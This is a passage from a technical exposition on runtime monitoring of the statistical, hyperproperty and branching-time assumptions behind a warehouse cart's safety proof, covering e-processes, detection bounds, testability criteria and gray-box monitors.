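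These results depend partly on how the cases were chosen. The true probabilities in the windy line are a simple function of the coordinates, so an engineer who picks coordinates as features has already guessed what kind of error to look for. In roughly a tenth of the runs with a false model, even the oracle raised no alarm within 10,000 steps.

### Too little evidence

Sethi and colleagues prove a lower bound on detection time that explains some of these failures. Suppose the environment is a Markov chain that keeps returning to all its states, and let πᵢ be the long-run share of time it spends in state i. For small α, the expected time to an alarm is at least about

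ln(1/α) / Σᵢ πᵢ KL(qᵢ‖pᵢ)

where qᵢ and pᵢ are the true and the modelled distributions after state i, and p is the permitted model that makes the sum smallest. An error in a rarely visited state contributes little to the sum. If the cart's model of braking is wrong only on wet floors, and the floor is wet in one frame out of 1,000, detection takes about 1,000 times as long as on a floor that is always wet. If the floor is never wet during the run, the true and the modelled environment produce the same observations, and no monitor can distinguish them. The cart may then have a long record without alarms and still brake badly in the first puddle.

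A deviation can also end before it leaves enough evidence. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a series of coin flips in which only the first coin has a different bias. Suppose the warehouse detector misses a visible person with probability 0.5 in the first frame and satisfies W5 afterwards. Compare it with a detector that misses with probability 0.01 in the first frame and then behaves identically. The probability of any event, including an alarm at any later time, differs by at most 0.49 between the two. An α-valid monitor with α = 0.05 therefore raises an alarm for the faulty detector with probability at most 0.54, even if the monitor runs forever.

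### When betting on the sequence has no power

W5 limits each frame separately. Other assumptions relate the frames to each other, such as the assumption that misses are independent and have the same unknown probability in every frame. Under this assumption, the environment can't choose a new probability after each history, so the argument for betting monitors doesn't apply.

For this assumption, in fact, no bettor can ever gain anything. After any history, the unknown probability p may still have any value strictly between 0 and 1, so a fair bet must satisfy

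p · e(miss) + (1 − p) · e(detection) ≤ 1

for all these values. As p approaches 1, this forces e(miss) ≤ 1, and as p approaches 0, it forces e(detection) ≤ 1. The wealth can't increase whatever happens. Ramdas and colleagues prove this for the larger class of *exchangeable* sequences, in which every reordering of a finite trace is as likely as the original.

They solve this by running one bettor for each possible value of p. Each bettor's bets are fair only for its own value, and the monitor raises an alarm when every bettor's wealth has reached 1/α. If the assumption is true with some value p₀, the wealth of the bettor for p₀ reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so the monitor is α-valid. The smallest wealth among the bettors is an **e-process**, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, under every distribution that the assumption allows.

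Suppose that misses and detections strictly alternate, and that each bettor bets that the outcome changes from one frame to the next with probability 0.9. Under this hypothesis, the sequence observed over seven frames has probability 0.5 · 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.27. Under any constant miss probability, it has probability at most about 0.0084. The smallest wealth is the ratio of these two probabilities, about 32, so the alarm comes in the seventh frame.

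Another solution is to give the monitor less information. In *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023), the monitor receives the observations in pairs. If a pair contains one miss and one detection, both orders are equally likely under exchangeability, so the monitor can bet on the order at even odds. The alternating detector produces the same order in every pair, so a monitor that bets on that order wins every time. Other large sets of hypotheses pose similar difficulties. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022) and *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) both use e-processes where ordinary supermartingales may be useless.

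E-processes can't distinguish two hypotheses whose difference never appears in a single run. Suppose the factory fits each detector with a lens that makes its miss rate either 1% or 3%, with equal probability. The sequence of misses is exchangeable, but its frames aren't independent, because an early miss makes the worse lens more likely. Yet every run looks like a run of independent frames with a miss rate of 1% or 3%. Any monitor that is α-valid for independent frames is therefore α-valid for this detector too, and Ramdas and colleagues call it futile to test one hypothesis against the other.

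### Hypotheses that no test separates

Whether any test can separate two hypotheses turns out to be a question of topology, as it was for traces. Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, answer it for independent observations from one fixed distribution. A set of distributions is closed if it contains all its limits, within the distributions that the two hypotheses cover. They illustrate their criteria with a coin of unknown bias p:

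| Hypotheses | What a test can achieve |
|---|---|
| p is rational; p is irrational | nothing reliable, even in the limit |
| p is rational; p is a rational number plus √2 | the right answer in the limit |
| p ≤ 1/2; p > 1/2 | also a bound on errors if the first is true |
| p < 1/2; p > 1/2 | also a bound on errors under either one |
| p < 1/2 − ε; p > 1/2 + ε | errors that shrink at a common rate for all p |

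A test can converge to the correct hypothesis as data accumulates exactly when each hypothesis is a countable union of closed sets of distributions. It can bound its errors under a hypothesis exactly when that hypothesis is closed. Closed sets of distributions play the same role for tests with an error bound as closed sets of traces play for monitors, where a finite trace can always refute a closed assumption if it is violated.

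No test can determine in the limit, for every possible bias, whether a coin's bias is rational or irrational. The proof resembles the adversary argument for W2. If such a test existed, then for any rational bias it would eventually answer "rational" with probability above 0.9. After the same number of flips, it would do so for all biases in a small surrounding interval too, because the probability of an answer after finitely many flips changes continuously with the bias p. This interval contains an irrational bias, for which the test would eventually answer "irrational" with probability above 0.9, again throughout some smaller interval. Repeating this forever closes in on a bias for which the test never settles. Cover showed in 1973 that a test can still be right for all rational biases and for all irrational ones outside a set of total length zero.

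Dembo and Peres proved in 1994 that countable unions of closed sets are sufficient, but noticed that such unions aren't always necessary. For example, if every measurement yields the same number, one exact measurement is enough to tell whether that number is rational. No instrument measures exactly, and Boeken and colleagues obtain their criterion by allowing only finite-precision tests. They build largely on Genin and Kelly's *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017), which instead excluded such cases with an assumption about the distributions.

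Many safety proofs assume conditional independence. Suppose the cart has a camera and a lidar, each of which misses a person with probability 1% in any given light. A proof that multiplies these probabilities to get a one in 10,000 chance that both miss assumes that the sensors fail independently at each light level. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the light level varies continuously, no finite-precision test can check this assumption, even in the limit. Testing becomes possible if one assumes a common bound on how abruptly one sensor's failure probabilities change with the light.

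The most useful question about a monitor is whether it can detect a false assumption with probability 1, a property called *power one*. *Power-one sequential tests for P against P^c* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) studies this for independent observations from one fixed distribution. If the distributions that the assumption allows form a compact set, a single α-valid test has power one against every distribution outside it. For example, the distributions allowed by "the miss rate is at most 1%" form a compact set. *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls* (2025) constructs tests for compact sets with the shortest possible expected detection time as α approaches 0.

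"The miss rate is *below* 1%" isn't compact, and a detector with a rate of exactly 1% escapes every monitor for it. Ram and Ramdas give a short proof for the general case, in which the assumption allows distributions with arbitrarily small divergence from the true distribution q. For each n, choose an allowed distribution pₙ with KL(q‖pₙ) ≤ 1/n². Over n frames, the divergence adds up to at most 1/n. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event in these n frames then differ by at most √(1/(2n)), so

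P(alarm by frame n under q) ≤ α + √(1/(2n))

As n grows, the right-hand side approaches α, so in the limit the monitor raises an alarm for this detector with probability at most α, the maximum allowed for a good detector.

### Putting a number on "eventually"

W2 can be made testable in the same way as W5, by assuming instead that during a dropout the signal returns with probability at least 0.1 in each frame, whatever has happened before. Every dropout then ends with probability 1, so the conclusion of a proof that uses W2 still holds with probability 1. The probability that the signal is absent throughout a given stretch of n frames is at most 0.9ⁿ, and 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. If the engineer chooses in advance which 29 frames of a dropout to test, and the signal is absent from all of them, the monitor can raise an alarm with α = 0.05.

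The 29-frame limit is valid only for a dropout chosen in advance, because among many dropouts, one that long becomes likely sooner or later. To cover the whole run, the monitor can divide α among the dropouts, allowing the kth a false-alarm probability of α/(k(k+1)), so that the total is α. The alarm then comes after 36 silent frames in the first dropout, 116 in the hundredth and 160 in the thousandth, which is 16 seconds at ten frames per second. A permanent dropout always triggers the alarm. Unlike a fixed deadline, this assumption allows an occasional long dropout.

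The assumption is testable only because it specifies the number 0.1. Suppose the engineer assumes only that the return probability is some positive constant p, and a monitor raises an alarm after n silent frames. A dropout lasts that long with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to 1 when p is small enough. No such monitor is α-valid, so this weaker assumption is as untestable as W2.

*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a monitor for more complicated assumptions, written as temporal-logic formulas, that also relies on a single number, a lower bound on the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. The monitor finds the chain that best explains the observations and compares it with all the chains that give a different answer about whether the formula holds. The confidence it reports is a lower bound on how much better the best chain explains the observations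 than those chains do. With probability 1, this confidence grows without limit.

### Rare events

Suppose a proof assumes that a shelf collapses with probability at most one in a million in each frame. The probability of any collapse in the first 50,000 frames is then at most 0.05, so a single collapse within those 83 minutes is enough for an alarm with α = 0.05. Equivalently, the monitor bets 1/50,000 of its initial money on a collapse in each of these frames, at odds of a million to one. A collapse then pays 20 times the initial money, which reaches the alarm threshold of 1/α. To watch for longer, the monitor has to place smaller bets, and one collapse may no longer be enough.

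Confirming the assumption takes much longer. If the collapse rate is slightly above one in a million, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no collapse in three million frames. The engineer therefore needs 83 hours without a collapse to reject higher rates at the 5% level. For a rate of one in a billion, this takes over nine years. These calculations assume a constant rate, but the rate may change as shelves age.

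A proof can often derive the probability of a rare event from those of more frequent ones. For example, the one-in-a-million bound on three given consecutive misses follows from W5, and a monitor can check the 1% behind it within minutes. But the bound also depends on the words "whatever has happened before" in W5. To test this condition, the monitor can bet only in frames that follow a miss, with a payoff of 50 for another miss and 0.505 for a detection. This is fair, because 0.01 · 50 + 0.99 · 0.505 is just under 1. The detector that alternates between missing people for 100 frames and detecting them for 9,900 satisfies W6, but this monitor raises the alarm at the detector's second miss. If a detector rarely misses anybody, the monitor rarely bets, and the engineer learns little about what happens after a miss.

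## Assumptions about several runs or about possible behaviour

Even a complete infinite trace may not be enough to determine whether W7 (the same command in the same state gives the same motion) or W8 (a stop without contact always remains possible) holds.

### Comparing runs

Let T be the set of all traces that the cart and its warehouse can produce. A **hyperproperty** is a set of sets of traces, and T satisfies a hyperproperty if T is one of those sets. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the notion in *Hyperproperties* (2009) because many security policies cannot be expressed as sets of traces. They also generalised Alpern and Schneider's theorem by showing that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

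One example is determinism across runs, meaning that two runs that start in the same state and receive the same commands show the same motion. Suppose determinism were an ordinary property P that each run had to satisfy on its own. A system with only one possible run is deterministic, so that run would have to satisfy P. Any run could be the only run of some system, so every run would satisfy P, and every system would count as deterministic.

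Assuming that the dynamics are continuous, meaning that nearby states lead to nearby motions, also involves comparing runs, as does assuming that people don't react to being monitored. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives another example, robustness, which requires that disturbances not push a system far from its expected course.

The evidence for or against a hyperproperty is a finite set of finite traces. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) points out that this evidence can grow in two ways: a recorded run can continue, or a new run can start. The evidence refutes a hyperproperty if the hyperproperty fails no matter how the evidence grows.

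Two finite traces can refute determinism. Suppose the cart starts two runs at the same place at 2.0 m/s and brakes fully in both. After one frame, its speed is 1.8 m/s in one run and 1.9 m/s in the other. No later frame or run can undo this difference. A hyperproperty is *k-safety* if every violation shows in at most k finite traces, so determinism is 2-safety. No finite set of runs can confirm determinism, because the next run may differ. Chalupa and colleagues prove the same for every requirement on all pairs, triples and so on of runs, unless the requirement is trivially true.

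Two runs in a warehouse rarely receive the same commands throughout. Finkbeiner gives a formula for *independence* that allows for this by requiring the outputs of two runs to agree only up to and including the first moment their inputs differ.

The general monitoring algorithm in Finkbeiner's survey stores every run and uses an automaton to track every combination of runs. A thousand runs make about half a million pairs. For W7, the monitor needs only a table of the motion that followed each combination of state and command. When a combination recurs, the monitor compares the new motion with the stored one.

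### Determinism with measured states

Two real-valued speeds are almost never exactly equal, so a monitor that compares only identical states may never find two to compare. Rounding makes equal readings common, but it also causes false alarms. Suppose the sensor rounds to one decimal place, and full braking always reduces the speed by exactly 0.23 m/s per frame. Speeds of 1.96 and 2.04 m/s both give the reading 2.0. One frame later the readings are 1.7 and 1.8, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the braking is deterministic.

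A monitor also can't refute the assumption that the law is continuous if the observed states are all different. Some continuous law fits any finite number of such observations, just as a continuous curve can pass through any finite number of points with different horizontal positions. Even if two very close states lead to very different motions, the law may be steep between them.

A monitor can refute the assumption once it contains a number, as with the deadline for W2. Assume that under the same command, the difference between two speeds grows by at most a factor L per frame. Let each reading have an error of at most Δ, and let two readings differ by r before a frame and by s after it. The true speeds then differed by at most r + 2Δ before the frame and differ by at least s − 2Δ after it, so the readings refute the assumption if

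s − 2Δ > L(r + 2Δ)

With L = 1 and Δ = 0.05 m/s, two runs that start braking at a reading of 2.0 m/s refute the assumption only if their readings later differ by more than 0.2 m/s. If the readings fall by 0.2 m/s per frame in one run and by 0.1 m/s per frame in the other, the difference exceeds 0.2 m/s in the third frame after braking starts.

A larger L makes the assumption more likely to be true but harder to refute. There may also be no suitable L. If the wheels start to slip above a certain speed, two almost equal speeds can lead to clearly different motions.

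All this assumes that the monitor receives the readings correctly. One altered frame in either run can make the monitor wrongly refute W7. Ferguson and colleagues only sketch how their treatment of lost and altered frames would extend to hyperproperties.

### One long run in place of several

A cart passes the same place at the same speed many times in a shift, so its monitor could treat each visit as the start of a new run. This requires the further assumption that the recorded state and the command contain everything that affects the next motion.

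For example, suppose every run starts with new brakes, which wear down in exactly the same way under the same commands. The cart is then deterministic across runs. Within one run, however, it brakes less well in the sixth month than in the first, so a monitor that compares visits would report that determinism had failed.

This report would still be useful for a safety proof. The proof's model usually computes the next state from the current one, so W7 has to mean that the *recorded* state and the command determine the motion. Two occasions with the same recorded state and command but different motions then refute W7, whether in one run or two. If "state" meant the complete physical state, no observation could refute W7, because the two occasions may have differed in something that no frame records.

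Comparing visits within one run can also miss a failure. Suppose the brake controller picks one of two settings at random each time it starts. The cart then brakes consistently within each run, so only a comparison between runs reveals the difference. One run can replace several only if whatever varies between runs also varies within that run.

### "For every run there is another run"

Suppose a lamp on the cart shows people whether the monitor is on, while the ceiling cameras record either way. The assumption that people don't react to being monitored could mean that they move identically in two runs that differ only in the lamp. Two runs can refute this version, but they would do so even if nobody looked at the lamp, because people don't move in exactly the same way twice.

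A more reasonable version allows for this variation: for every possible run, there is a possible run with the lamp off in which everybody moves in the same way. HyperLTL, a temporal logic with quantifiers over traces, expresses it as

∀π ∃π′ □(the lamp is off in π′, and π and π′ agree on everything else)

This has the form of *noninference*, a security requirement in Finkbeiner's survey. It requires that replacing all secret inputs with a dummy value does not change what an outside observer sees.

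No set of runs can refute this version. If a recorded run has no partner yet, the partner may be the next run. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, prove a general result about formulas ∀π ∃π′ □F, where F compares the frames of two runs at the same moment. Such a formula is unmonitorable in the classical sense exactly when two conditions hold:

- Every frame has at least one partner frame under F.
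- Some frame is not its own partner.

The lamp example meets both. Switching the lamp off in a frame gives that frame's partner, and a frame with the lamp on is not its own partner.

No finite set of finite traces can refute such a formula. The set of *all* infinite traces extends any such set and satisfies the formula, because one can build a partner for each trace frame by frame. No finite set of finite traces can confirm the formula either, because one can extend the recorded traces to the same length and then add to each a frame v that is not its own partner. If no other runs occur, all runs show v at that moment, so none has a partner.

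For an assumption in a safety proof, the important half of the argument is the first, which uses only the first condition. If that condition fails, one frame without a partner refutes the formula, but then the monitor doesn't need to compare runs.

An engineer can still test a statistical version of the assumption by switching the lamp on at random and comparing how fast people move with it on and off. If people react to the cameras, this test doesn't help, because they react in every recorded run.

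### Gray-box monitoring

The impossibility proof assumes that the system might produce any set of traces. In **gray-box monitoring**, the monitor also has a description of what the system can do, and it ignores continuations that the description rules out. Suppose an interlock keeps aisle 5 locked and empty whenever the lamp is off. One run with the lamp on and somebody in aisle 5 then refutes the lamp assumption, because no run with the lamp off can match it.

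Stucki and colleagues apply the idea to a privacy requirement under which a program may collect only data that it uses. For any two values of an input, there must be some setting of the other inputs for which the outputs differ. For example, a program that takes two numbers and always returns the first gives the output 1 for both (1, 1) and (1, 2). Without knowledge of the program, a monitor can't refute the requirement from these two runs, since (5, 1) and (5, 2) might still give different outputs. A monitor that knows the program can rule out any such difference, so the two runs are enough to refute the requirement.

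Their monitor collects runs and uses an automatic theorem prover to check whether the program could still produce the missing ones. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so the monitor sometimes has to output "?". If the program accepts infinitely many inputs, the monitor can only refute the requirement, never confirm it from finitely many runs, even with perfect knowledge of the program.

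Chalupa and colleagues put the added knowledge into the specification as a *generator*, a function that constructs candidate partners for each observed run. For a refutation to be sound, the generator must produce every partner that the system could produce, ignoring differences that don't affect whether the formula holds. Extra candidates don't make a refutation unsound, but they may hide a violation.

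Sometimes the partner doesn't have to be a run of the system. Suppose several carts update a shared map at the same time, and the proof assumes that the result is always the same as if they had taken turns. A finite log has finitely many orderings, so the monitor can try them all and refute the assumption if none gives the logged result. Chalupa and colleagues monitor a requirement of this kind, called linearizability.

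Added knowledge is an assumption, and it should not come from the world model the monitor is meant to test. The interlock is a better source because an electrician can inspect it independently of the model.

### What the cart could have done

Suppose the cart drives past somebody without braking. The trace shows that there was no contact, but not whether the cart could have stopped. If the cart brakes and still hits the person, the frame with the contact refutes W8, since a stop without contact is no longer possible, but this comes too late to prevent the collision. The earlier frames don't show when W8 failed, because the cart might have avoided the person by steering away.

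No finite set of contact-free runs can refute W8. There could be a second warehouse that can produce all the recorded runs, but where the cart can also stop on the spot from every state and contact never occurs. W8 is true in that warehouse, so a monitor that rejected W8 after these runs would be wrong there. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023) use the same argument in *If At First You Don't Succeed* for any claim that a system *can* perform some action. Ruling out the second warehouse because no real cart stops on the spot requires knowledge about carts, which makes the monitoring gray-box.

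Even the complete set of traces may not be enough to tell whether an assumption holds. Suppose that in one warehouse, a cart that enters an aisle can always choose between stopping and driving on. In another, a hidden valve jams as the cart enters, so that sometimes the cart can only stop and sometimes it can only drive on. If the frames don't record the valve, the two warehouses produce the same traces, but in the second the cart can't always stop. Claims about which continuations are possible at a given moment are called *branching-time* properties. Some of them, including the claim that the cart can always stop, are not hyperproperties.

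### Which branching-time claims several runs can refute

A single run can refute claims that something cannot happen. Achilleos and colleagues show that several runs together can also refute certain claims containing "or". One such claim is that the cart, in its starting state, either cannot open its load clamp or cannot drive off. If one run begins with the clamp opening and another begins with the cart driving off, the two runs together refute the claim, though neither does alone.

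The same claim about the state after docking is harder to refute. One run may show docking and then the clamp opening, and another may show docking and then driving off. Together they refute the claim only if docking leads to the same state both times, so the refutation requires assuming W7 for docking.

Achilleos and colleagues also prove that this list is complete for systems whose internal steps are deterministic. If one of their monitors can reject every system that violates a claim, without false alarms, then that claim is equivalent to one built from "cannot" claims using "and", "after every such action", indefinite repetition, and "or" where only deterministic actions come before it. This excludes W8 and other claims that something can happen.

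A claim that joins n alternatives about different actions with "or" takes at least n runs to refute. If the claim must hold again after each round of actions, the number of runs needed may have no upper limit. One example needs two runs for some faulty systems and three or four for others. The monitor is passive, so it can't make the system produce the missing runs. The theory also requires every run to start in the same state, which is realistic for a program that somebody restarts but not for a warehouse full of people.

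A monitor can refute more assumptions when traces hold more information. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, in *A Framework for Parameterized Monitorability*, let a trace record actions the system could not perform, as well as results of static analysis up to a fixed depth. With recorded inabilities, a monitor can refute claims that the system can do something. If braking is the cart's only way to stop and a sensor reports that the brakes have lost pressure while the cart is moving, the frame containing that report refutes W8, perhaps long before the cart meets anybody. The refutation is as reliable as the pressure sensor.

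### Computing a safe stop

Most brakes have no sensor that detects every kind of failure, so an engineer may instead have the monitor compute in each frame whether a safe stop exists. At 2 m/s, full braking is a safe stop if nobody is within the 3-metre margin.

This margin depends on the world model's braking distance and its limit on people's speed, and either may be wrong. If oil on the floor halves the braking rate, the cart needs 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. People can cover 4 metres in that time, so the safe distance is 6 metres. If somebody is 4 metres away, the monitor reports that a safe stop is possible when it may not be.

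The check is still useful because it can reveal states from which no safe stop is guaranteed under the model. Suppose somebody steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres in front of the cart and, according to the model, no braking command is certain to avoid contact. Then either W8 is false in this state or the model is too pessimistic, for example because the brakes are better than modelled. The state therefore refutes the combination of the model and W8, and a proof that uses both no longer covers the run. If the proof derived W8 from the model, the run must already have departed from the model. An alarm is therefore informative even if the model is wrong, although the absence of alarms is only as reliable as the model.

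A proof that the moving cart touches nobody can also avoid W8. It needs only W1 and the assumption that whenever the cart brakes fully, it stops within 1 second and 1 metre. The second assumption is about stops that the cart actually makes, so it is a safety property, and a monitor can refute it from one run. But the monitor may refute it during a stop that was supposed to protect somebody. Test stops in an empty aisle can reveal bad brakes earlier, although applying their results to later stops relies on W7, with a stated tolerance.
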